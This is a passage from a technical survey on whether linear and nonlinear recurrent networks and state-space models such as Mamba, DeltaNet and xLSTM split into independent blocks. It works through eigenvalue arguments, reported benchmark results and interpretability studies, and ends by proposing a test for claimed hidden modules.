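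Pinna and colleagues show that if a linear reservoir has a multilayer readout and its recurrent weights are drawn independently from one probability density, then with probability 1 some diagonal model with a multilayer readout produces the same output for every input. This equivalence does not directly cover ParalESN, the model they test, because ParalESN combines neighbouring modes with a short convolution and applies tanh before the trained readout. The convolution saves memory. On a standard digit-image task, dense reservoirs ran out of memory at about 100,000 units, while ParalESN still fitted.

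Pinna and colleagues also conclude that diagonal reservoirs are as expressive as standard nonlinear ones. This conclusion relies on earlier theorems that linear reservoirs with flexible readouts can approximate any input-output rule with fading memory, where the influence of old inputs dies away. A diagonal model that approximates a tanh network may need many more units, and its modes need not correspond to anything in the tanh network.

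### Why blocks are almost always present

Almost every linear recurrence splits into blocks of size one or two in a suitable real basis. Each real eigenvalue gives a 1×1 block, and each complex-conjugate pair gives a 2×2 block of the form [[a, -b], [b, a]]. The exceptions are matrices that cannot be diagonalised over the complex numbers, which must have a repeated eigenvalue, so their entries satisfy a polynomial equation. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) point out in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* that these matrices therefore have measure zero, and that an arbitrarily small change to the entries makes any of them diagonalisable.

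A linear recurrent model splits into independent parts whether or not it has been trained. A 128×128 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has on average about 9.5 real eigenvalues and 59 complex pairs, which give roughly 69 blocks. Finding 69 independent parts by diagonalising the recurrent matrix of a trained linear model of this size therefore does not show that training produced them. Larger modules are no better evidence, because any grouping of the blocks is also an exact split. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to divide 69 blocks into two groups, and the recurrent matrix gives no reason to prefer any of them.

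The evidence for a module therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the inputs that drive a mode and the outputs that use it. The individual weights in P⁻¹U and CP are not reliable for this, since doubling the length of an eigenvector halves the mode's input weights and doubles its output weights. Their product does not change. In the two-unit network with U = (1, 2)ᵀ and C = (1, 2), the products are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 for the sum mode and (-0.5) × (-1) = 0.5 for the difference mode. After a single input of 1, the output t steps later is

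4.5 × 0.5ᵗ + 0.5 × 1.5ᵗ.

The difference mode contributes a tenth of the output at first and three quarters after three steps. If one set of modes in a trained model had large products only for one kind of input and one kind of output, that would be evidence of specialisation, unlike the block form of the recurrence, because random weights would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Independent modes can also be misleading when a matrix is close to one that cannot be diagonalised. No linear change of basis decouples the earlier example, [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]], but changing the zero to 0.000001 makes it diagonalisable, with eigenvalues 0.501 and 0.499 and eigenvectors (1, 0.001) and (1, -0.001). The state (0, 1) is then 500 times the first eigenvector minus 500 times the second. These two large vectors nearly cancel, so neither mode is meaningful alone. The condition number of P measures this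 problem and is 1,000 here. It appears in Rochau's bound on how much a state can grow.

Designers sometimes deliberately choose a state matrix that cannot be diagonalized. Part of H3, an early state-space language model, is a shift register that passes each stored value to the next position and discards the oldest. The eigenvalues of its matrix are all zero and, as Rochau notes, it has no basis of eigenvectors.

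### Transitions that depend on the input

A fixed recurrent matrix treats every input in the same way. *Selective* state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, let the current input change the transition:

h(t+1) = A(x(t)) h(t) + b(x(t)).

When the transition matrix A(x) depends on the input, the update is still linear in h, but the modes stay separate only if a single P puts every A(x) into block form. In the two-unit example, if the input multiplies all of W by one number g(x), the eigenvectors stay the same and the modes remain independent, with factors 0.5g(x) and 1.5g(x). If the input instead scales each unit separately, it might multiply the first row of W by 1 and the second by 0.2. The transition is then [[1, -0.5], [-0.1, 0.2]], which is also the Jacobian at one of the tanh network's fixed points, so the gate mixes the sum and difference modes just as the slopes of tanh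 do.

Rochau says the finest split requires all the transitions to be diagonalisable and to commute with one another, the same condition that a nonlinear network's Jacobians had to meet.

When the blocks are larger than 1×1, the transition matrices only have to share the same invariant subspaces and need not commute within a block. The algorithms described earlier for finding common blocks can look for a basis in which all the matrices have this block structure.

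Almost every matrix is diagonalisable on its own, but two matrices drawn at random almost never commute, and Rochau notes that sufficiently small changes cannot make a non-commuting pair commute. If a model's transitions could depend freely on the input and training still gave them common blocks, those blocks would be evidence of structure.

In most existing models, however, the architecture fixes the diagonal basis. Mamba's transitions are diagonal, and Mamba 2 uses a single number for each head, which is a group of state coordinates kept separate from the others. Mamba 3 rotates fixed pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the input. Rotations of the same pair commute, so one complex basis diagonalises them all. Rochau classifies all three as models with a fixed diagonal basis.

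No single change of basis diagonalises all of DeltaNet's transitions. For each input, DeltaNet computes a key vector k of length 1 and multiplies the state by I - βkkᵀ, which weakens or erases the part of the state along k. Let β be 1 and start from the state (1, 0). Erasing along (1, 0) gives (0, 0), and erasing along (1, 1)/√2 afterwards leaves the state at (0, 0). In the opposite order, the state becomes (0.5, -0.5) and then (0, -0.5). The two transitions therefore do not commute, although each is symmetric and easy to diagonalise on its own. Rochau reaches the same conclusion for Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 with generic weights.

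### A basis that changes over time

If no fixed basis works, one may let the basis change at every step. Write h(t) = Q(t)z(t), where Q(t) can depend on all earlier inputs. The new transition is then Q(t+1)⁻¹A(x(t))Q(t), and choosing

Q(t+1) = A(x(t)) Q(t), with Q(0) = I,

turns it into the identity matrix. Rochau shows that every linear recurrence with invertible transitions has such a form with the same outputs. The state then changes only when an input is added to it.

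Like the unrestricted coordinates discussed earlier, this construction removes the coupling too easily, since it works even for a dense model with random transitions. The input and readout maps now contain the product of all transitions so far and its inverse, so computing them requires running the original dynamics. A fixed P avoids this problem because the new maps depend only on inputs that the old ones already used. The same construction diagonalises the Jacobians of a tanh network with invertible W along any single trajectory, but we cannot infer anything about modules from that either.

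Some moving bases are still useful for computation. In Mamba 3, successive rotations of a pair of state coordinates combine into one rotation by the sum of their angles. Mamba 3's software keeps a running sum of these angles, applies the corresponding rotation when writing to and reading from the state, and leaves only a real decay factor in the recurrence. The recurrence therefore includes rotations in only one of its two equivalent forms.

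### What diagonal models cannot compute

Fixing the basis of input-dependent transitions limits what a model can do. Ebrahimi and Memisevic study this with *bilinear* models, in which the update is h(t+1) = A(x(t))h(t) and the entries of A are linear functions of the input. If the transitions commute, the final state depends on which inputs arrived but not on their order, so no readout can recover the order.

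This is no loss for tasks that don't depend on the order of the inputs. Parity, the task of determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, needs only a coordinate that changes sign at each 1. A diagonal model can do this if its entries can be negative, but Mamba's are positive, so it can't use this method. Adding numbers modulo 10 is also independent of order, and a 2×2 block can do it by rotating the state by 36° for each unit added. Order does matter when rearranging objects. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

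Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained models on sequences of 2 to 10 inputs and tested them on sequences of length 500. They used both modular addition and randomly generated state machines, in which a table gives the next state for every combination of state and input. All models had 256 hidden units. The scores are scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Transition | Addition modulo 10 | 5-state machine | 10-state machine | 25-state machine |
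|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, real | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2×2 rotations | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free 2×2 blocks | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Free 8×8 blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Free 64×64 blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every real matrix with complex eigenvalues has rotating blocks in some basis, but that basis can differ between inputs. Free 2×2 blocks allow for this, unlike fixed rotations. The rotations also scored less than 1 on addition, although they can represent it exactly, plausibly because small errors in the learned angles can add up over 500 steps.

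Adding an input term makes order matter even in a diagonal model, because older inputs have decayed for longer. In practice, this does not seem to make up for the missing interactions. *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) tests models with such terms. Its Block-Diagonal LRU (BD-LRU) divides the state into blocks of size m, and the input sets every entry within a block. The models read a sequence of permutations and must output the combined permutation after each one.

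| Model | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD-LRU, m = 1 (diagonal) | 0.563 | 0.343 | 0.215 |
| BD-LRU, m = 2 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.338 |
| BD-LRU, m = 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.484 |
| BD-LRU, m = 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| BD-LRU, m = 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mamba 2 | 0.657 | 0.429 | 0.261 |
| LSTM (nonlinear) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Accuracy may improve at these block sizes because of the number of dimensions needed to represent the permutations. The six permutations of three items act like the rotations and reflections of a triangle, which need two dimensions. The 24 permutations of four items act like the symmetries of a tetrahedron, which need three, and the 120 permutations of five items need four. This does not fully explain the results, since the model with m = 4 still makes errors on five items. BD-LRU also restricts the entries of its blocks to keep the state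 bounded, so these dimensions alone do not determine which tasks it can learn.

The blocks helped most when data were scarce. With 250 training sequences for three items, BD-LRU with m = 3 had perfect accuracy, while the LSTM, a standard gated network with dense nonlinear recurrence, reached 0.316.

Dubinin and colleagues also tested the Higher-order LRU (H-LRU), in which each coordinate depends on its own last m values. In matrix form this model also has m×m blocks, whose eigenvalues can be negative or complex, and its transitions generally do not commute. Yet with m = 5 it scored 0.622, 0.448 and 0.377 on the three tasks, not far above the diagonal model, so block size alone is not enough for a high score. Only the first row of each block depends on the input, and the other rows shift old values along. The eigenvalues of a block therefore do not show whether it can carry out a computation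 that needs several coordinates to interact.

The advantage is much smaller for ordinary text. Dubinin and colleagues trained language models with about 210 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and measured perplexity (lower is better). The diagonal model scored 20.7, BD-LRU with m = 2 scored 19.8, and BD-LRU with m = 8 scored 20.5. Mamba 2 scored 18.7 and DeltaNet 16.6, while the LSTM, which had solved all three permutation tasks, was worst at 31.6. Dubinin and colleagues suggest that low perplexity on web text depends mostly on retrieving earlier associations and seldom on tracking a hidden state. If so, small independent modes may be adequate for much of language modelling, though some language tasks may still need larger blocks.

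### The cost of larger blocks

Small blocks are popular mainly because they are fast. Two linear steps, first h → A₁h + b₁ and then h → A₂h + b₂, combine into one:

h → A₂A₁h + A₂b₁ + b₂.

The result has the same form as the original steps, so a computer can combine neighbouring pairs of steps at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This method, called a *parallel scan*, handles 4,096 steps in about 12 rounds. It does not apply directly to a tanh network, because two tanh steps do not combine into a single tanh step.

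The product A₂A₁ requires the most computation. For n state coordinates, it takes about n³ multiplications if the matrices are dense, n if they are diagonal, and (n/m)m³ = nm² if they are block-diagonal with m × m blocks. With n = 1,024, this is about a billion for dense matrices, 1,024 for diagonal ones, and 16,384 for 4 × 4 blocks.

Actual running times differ less, since graphics processors handle small blocks efficiently. In models with about a million parameters each and sequences of length 4,096, Dubinin and colleagues measured 4.0 milliseconds per training step for m = 1, 4.5 for m = 4, 6.4 for m = 8 and 89.2 for an LSTM. A fully dense bilinear model has the separate problem of size. With n state coordinates and d input coordinates, it has n²d recurrent weights, or about 16.8 million for n = d = 256.

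Larger blocks also make stability harder to control. In a diagonal model, the training parameters directly set the size of each eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a larger block are harder to obtain from its parameters, and if its entries depend on the input, the state can grow over a sequence of transitions that are each stable. Dubinin and colleagues prevent this growth by scaling each row so that the absolute values of its recurrent and input gates sum to 1. If the state starts at zero, its largest coordinate then never exceeds the largest input value, both taken in absolute value. Without this scaling, accuracy on one test task improved much more slowly with block size.

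### Separate blocks in nonlinear recurrences

Restricting a linear recurrence with a fixed matrix to a diagonal matrix excludes almost no models, since nearly every dense matrix has a diagonal equivalent. But when the recurrence contains an elementwise activation, requiring a block-diagonal matrix rules out most dense networks, as shown earlier.

xLSTM, an architecture that Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains both cases. Its mLSTM layers have gates that do not read the previous hidden state, so their recurrence is linear, and Rochau counts them among the diagonal models. Its sLSTM layers have gates that do read the previous state, which makes their recurrence nonlinear. They also have heads, and the recurrent matrices are block-diagonal with one block per head, so units interact within a head but not across heads.

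With 1,024 units and four heads, each recurrent matrix of an sLSTM has 262,144 weights instead of 1,048,576. If the recurrence were linear and the matrix fixed, a suitable change of basis could make up for the missing weights. But the sLSTM's gates act on individual units, so the obstacle that prevents a tanh network from changing its basis applies here too. The earlier uniqueness theorem does not cover gated networks, so some dense sLSTMs may have an equivalent with heads. There is no general method for finding one, however, so the heads should count as a real restriction. Like the blocks of ParaRNN, they are coordinate blocks by design.

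This restriction does not necessarily hurt performance. Elelimy and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear versions of Recurrent Trace Units (RTUs), which store the state in pairs of real numbers. At every step, each pair rotates by an angle θ and shrinks by a factor r. The linear version applies the activation after the recurrence, and the nonlinear version applies it to both members of the pair before storing them.

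With the activation inside, the pairs remain separate, but r and θ lose their simple meaning. If r = 1, θ = 90° and there is no input, the linear pair moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (-1, 0) and (0, -1), and returns to the start after four steps. With ReLU, it moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0), where it stays, even though the block's eigenvalues are those of an endless oscillation.

Elelimy and colleagues chose separate pairs because they train the network with real-time recurrent learning, which updates it as data arrive without needing to store earlier steps. This method tracks how every weight affects every unit, which takes a number of operations proportional to n⁴ per step in a dense network of n units. In an RTU, the weights of a pair affect only that pair, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of units. The nonlinear version has the same advantage,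 because the reduction comes from separating the pairs and not from linearity.

The experiments used reinforcement learning tasks that require memory. In one group, an agent controlled simulated jointed bodies but observed only positions or only velocities. With about 24,000 recurrent parameters per model, RTUs outperformed both LRUs and GRUs. GRUs are gated networks with dense nonlinear recurrence, and they were trained by a different method that looks back only a limited number of steps, so the comparison with them does not isolate the effect of the blocks.

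The comparison between the two kinds of RTU is cleaner because they share a training method and differ mainly in where the activation acts. In a task where the agent saw its target only at the beginning of an episode, the nonlinear RTU, which has no dense equivalent, did better than the linear RTU over 30 runs. The GRU performed about as well as the linear RTU.

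## What trained networks show

The exact results cover every input sequence or every state, but a trained network only has to work on the inputs of its task. Dräger's ablation experiments used tanh networks that have no bias and start from the zero state, like those in the uniqueness theorem. For generic weights, the theorem implies that any change to W alters the output for some input sequence if U and C stay fixed. On the task, though, some changes to W had no measurable effect, while others ruined performance.

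### Removing couplings from trained tanh networks

The experiments use the Schur decomposition mentioned earlier, W = QTQᵀ, where Q is orthogonal and T holds the eigenvalues of W in diagonal blocks. Each entry of T above these blocks is a one-way coupling from a later block to an earlier one. For example, for the matrix [[1, -0.5], [-0.1, 0.2]], T has the eigenvalues 1.058 and 0.142 on its diagonal and a coupling of size 0.4 above it. A symmetric matrix, such as the one in the running example, has no such couplings.

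Dräger orders the blocks by eigenvalue magnitude, and the leading group contains those within 10% of the largest. He then removes one or more groups of couplings and reruns the network with its input and readout weights unchanged. Refitting the readout would instead test whether the state still contains the information somewhere.

In the copy task, a network reads eight symbols, each consisting of eight values of 1 or -1, and then repeats the sequence without further input. The score is the share of correct signs over the next 128 symbols, so guessing gives about 0.5. These are the results for one network with 72 units:

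| Couplings removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Among the remaining blocks | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.876 |
| From the remaining blocks into the leading group | 0.639 |
| All three groups | 0.624 |

The harmless removal involved few couplings. The leading group takes up 64 of the 72 dimensions, so the other eight have at most 28 couplings among them, compared with 512 from those eight into the leading group. With all the couplings removed, W consists of independent blocks in the Schur basis, and the network performs only a little better than chance.

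This failure does not rule out blocks in a non-orthogonal basis. A linear network with the matrix [[1, -0.5], [-0.1, 0.2]] has two independent modes, yet deleting its Schur coupling of 0.4 would change its eigenvectors and therefore its output. A drop in accuracy shows that the network depends on the coupling, but the coupling may exist only because two separate modes are not orthogonal.

A second 72-unit network had almost no couplings to remove, because training kept its recurrent matrix W block-diagonal in an orthogonal basis. It scored 1.000 before and after the removals. A tanh network can therefore solve this task with a recurrent matrix that is block-diagonal after a change of basis. The experiment does not show that the blocks work independently, since tanh can still mix them.

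For three other tasks, Dräger trained three networks of 64 units each. He measured the squared error divided by the variance of the target, so a network that always outputs the mean scores 1.

| Task | Error of the intact network | Increase without couplings into the leading group | Increase without couplings among the remaining blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 0.0048 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
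| Sine generation | 0.0036 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.0104 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

The removal that was harmless in the copy network raised the sine networks' error to about twice that of a constant output. The removed part was roughly a sixth of T, measured by Frobenius norm. So no group of couplings was safe to remove in every task.

Dräger also gives a less interesting explanation for the harmless removals. The tasks are low-dimensional, so the activity may occupy only a few directions, and couplings between unused directions can be removed without harm. He did not measure how much the removed couplings overlap with the activity. The reported results come from only a few networks, all with one layer and 64 or 72 units.

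### Searching for modules in a rotated basis

The Schur basis comes from W alone, but one can also search for a basis that separates the tasks a network performs. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, gave a reason to try this. They trained networks on 15 tasks and grouped the units by the parts of each task in which their activity varied. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU with only positive outputs, the units formed clusters, and silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Tanh networks showed a similar grouping of task periods but no such clusters of units, so they concluded that the clusters in these networks were "not aligned to unit axes". They suggest that positive outputs, together with a penalty on activity, favour separating computations along the unit axes.

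Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for the missing clusters directly. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks. For each pair of tasks they chose to separate, they looked for a basis in which one part of the state was enough for task A and another part was enough for task B, with the rest left over. The search covered reordered units, rotations, and general linear bases with a limit on how much they stretch the state. They then ran the full nonlinear network with one part set to zero at every step.

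The score for a pair of tasks is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. In one pair, the tasks were responding opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. On this pair, the softplus network scored 0.59 with groups of units and 0.73 with a rotation. The tanh network scored 0.00 with units ranked by task variance, 0.08 after a search for a better grouping, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear basis. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, the best score in a tanh network was 0.002.

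A flexible search might produce such a separation by itself, so Saha and colleagues added controls in a second experiment. Ten tanh networks received motion and color signals together and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Neither groups of units nor rotations separated the two computations, but general linear bases averaged 0.261. Random bases with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and bases fitted to shuffled targets scored 0.010. The networks were about 87% accurate and guessing gives 50%, so reducing one task to guessing while leaving the other intact would score only about 0.37.

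This is good evidence that trained tanh networks can have functional parts that mix units. It is consistent with the proof that a dense, invertible W allows no exact split. Setting part of the state to zero shows that a task depends on that part, but the other parts may still influence it.

Testing tasks in separate trials may also hide the mixing. In the two-unit tanh network, the coupling term uv² is zero unless both modes are active, and a mode at zero stays at zero. If a network performs two tasks at different times and uses a different mode for each, the modes can appear independent even though they would interact if both were active. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

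In the motion and color networks, reading a variable from the state was a poor guide to what the network used. The single direction that best predicted the motion signal explained 77% of its variance, but removing that direction changed the accuracy by less than 0.5%.

### Two ReLU networks in the unit basis

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain completely. One family consists of ReLU networks without biases that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

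The smallest of these has two units, reads two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right, with weights of the same signs. It has

W = [[-1, 1], [1, -1]] and U = (1, -1)ᵀ.

The modes of this W are again the sum and the difference of the units, with eigenvalues 0 and -2. The input reaches only the difference mode, and the output depends only on it, so the sum mode looks irrelevant.

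Suppose the inputs are 1 and then 1.5. A linear network moves to (1, -1) and then to (-0.5, 0.5), which wrongly indicates that the second number is smaller. It compares the second number with twice the first, and would be wrong for about 10% of pairs of random Gaussian numbers. The ReLU network moves to (1, 0) and then to (0.5, 0), which gives the right answer. ReLU sets the second unit to zero, which halves the difference mode and creates a sum mode. This mixing of the modes removes the unwanted factor of two, so it is part of how this network solves its task.

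A larger network in the family has 16 units and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. After positive rescaling, which ReLU permits, ARC found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. Their updates are approximately

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t)), h₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) - h₂(t) - h₄(t)).

Let s be the sum h₂ + h₄. At each step, neuron 2 takes the value s, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number x exceeds s, or zero if x is smaller. The new sum is therefore the larger of s and x, so it equals the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum and neuron 4 holds the latest increase. With the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair (h₂, h₄) moves through (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7) and (1.2, 0).

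The eigenvalues of this block do not indicate this memory. The matrix [[1, 1], [-1, -1]] has two eigenvalues of zero, and its square is the zero matrix. A linear network with this block would lose every number two steps after storing it, but the ReLU pair can keep a maximum until the end of the sequence.

Neurons 6 and 7 receive input from this pair and almost nothing from the other units. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum. Neuron 1 uses all four of these neurons to leave out the third-latest number instead. Maxima that leave out one position are useful for this task. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand from ten of them, and it is 99% accurate.

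Influence among the five neurons runs almost entirely one way. Neurons 2 and 4 drive 6 and 7, and all four drive neuron 1. Reordering the neurons therefore makes the matrix approximately block-triangular, but the groups are not decoupled. Most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those of the handmade network. The analysis was a search for small weights between units, so it doesn't rule out a mixed basis that would simplify the other 11. But it shows that a useful part of a trained network can be visible without changing basis.

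### Different weights for the same task

A block found in one network may be an accident of its training. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to study how much solutions to the same task differ. The tasks were remembering bits, comparing two delayed pulses, generating sine waves and tracking a position from velocity. For each setting in the main experiments, they trained 50 tanh networks of 128 units from different random starting weights.

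To compare two recurrent matrices, Huang and colleagues reorder the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measure the remaining difference:

d(W₁, W₂) = min ‖W₁ - PᵀW₂P‖,

where P ranges over all permutations. In a later summary with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) explain that the numbering of the neurons does not affect a network's function. A rotation generally does affect it when the activation is tanh, so allowing rotations would make different networks look the same.

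The distance does not account for sign flips, which tanh also permits. In the running example, flipping the sign of one unit changes the off-diagonal weights from -0.5 to 0.5. With matching changes to U and C, the network's outputs stay the same, but the distance between the old and new W is 1.41, compared with a size of 1.58 for W itself. The reported distances may therefore overstate the real differences between networks.

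To compare the networks' dynamics, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts each network's activity from its recent activity, then compared these maps up to a rotation, which is appropriate because the maps are linear. As the tasks became harder, the dynamics of different networks became more similar while their weights became more different. Both dynamics and weights were more alike in larger networks and in networks trained with a penalty that favoured sparse or low-rank weights.

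Networks with similar dynamics can have quite different recurrent matrices, so the blocks in one network's matrix W are weak evidence about how networks in general solve the task. Some divisions recur, however. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, but in most training runs the population that produced one of the rhythms stayed relatively independent.

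A fixed basis can also completely fail to show how a network solves its task. The networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* tend to keep information in subspaces that change over time, so no single change of basis P would track it.

### How close tanh networks stay to their linear range

The modes of W describe a tanh network well only if its units stay in the nearly straight part of tanh. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), a physics paper that uses a tanh network without recurrence, measures how far the units depart from this range by averaging 1 - φ′(vᵢ) over them. For tanh this equals the average of tanh²(vᵢ), so in the standard form it is the mean squared value of the units after the update. It is 0 in the linear range and approaches 1 as the units saturate. One step of the two-unit network from (0.8, 0) gives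 about 0.29.

Measurements of this kind seem scarce for trained tanh recurrent networks, and Dräger reports none for his. One clear case of networks far outside the linear range comes from *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), which added noise to the units' inputs during training. The flat parts of tanh suppress such noise, and training pushed the units there until they were almost binary. W's modes cannot describe such a network even approximately.

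The average also doesn't show how slopes differ between units, which matters more for hidden blocks. If both slopes in the two-unit network are 0.5, the sum and difference modes are uncoupled to first order. If the slopes are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is the same, but a small change in the difference mode enters the next sum mode with a weight of 0.6. A study of hidden blocks should therefore report how much the slopes vary among the units that each block mixes.

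### A test for a claimed hidden block

Almost every matrix W has a block-diagonal form P⁻¹WP, as shown earlier, so finding one does not establish a hidden block. A useful test also has to include the activation. Existing experiments each do part of such a test. Dräger removes couplings from W but in a single basis, while Saha and colleagues compare several bases but remove parts of the state. No published experiment seems to remove all the coupling between two proposed blocks.

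The test starts with a basis P and a division into blocks, chosen without using the trials kept for testing. One first sets the entries of P⁻¹WP outside the blocks to zero. This leaves the coupling that comes from φ. To remove that too, one computes the next value of each block while holding the inputs to all other blocks constant:

z_k(t+1) = [P⁻¹φ(P s⁽ᵏ⁾)]_k.

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the current input to block k, including its share of the external input and the bias. For the other blocks, it contains their average inputs over many trials. Averages are safer than zeros, because zeros could push the units into a range they never otherwise reach and cause errors unrelated to the coupling. In the two-unit tanh network the averages can be zero, and this gives two separate tanh units, with z₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5z₁(t)) and z₂(t+1) = tanh(1.5z₂(t)).

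One then runs the decoupled network alongside the original for the full task, with the same inputs and the original readout. A single step is not enough, because a small error can grow, as it did when the two-unit tanh network started from (0.08, 0). The comparison should cover the modes as well as the output, because the readout may give an error no weight, or a large mode may make the error hard to see.

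The result needs two comparisons:

- **Random bases.** These should have the same block sizes and the same amount of stretching as P. They should also lie within the directions that the activity uses, since separating empty directions costs nothing.
- **The unit basis.** If the best grouping of units into blocks of the same sizes works equally well, there is no reason to claim that the blocks mix units.

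Repeating the test with smaller and larger inputs and starting states shows whether the blocks stay separate beyond the linear approximation. If they separate only at small amplitudes, the separation is a property of that approximation. The claim that the network has separate blocks is much stronger if they stay separate at the amplitudes of the task while the slopes of the activation functions vary widely. In a ReLU network without biases, rescaling the inputs and starting states together doesn't change which units are active, so the test has to vary the inputs in a way that does.

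The whole procedure should also cover several independently trained networks and give the right answer in known cases. A ParaRNN with its units in random order should pass in the unit basis. The earlier network with two pairs of clones should pass in a mixed basis, and the two-unit tanh network should fail at ordinary amplitudes.
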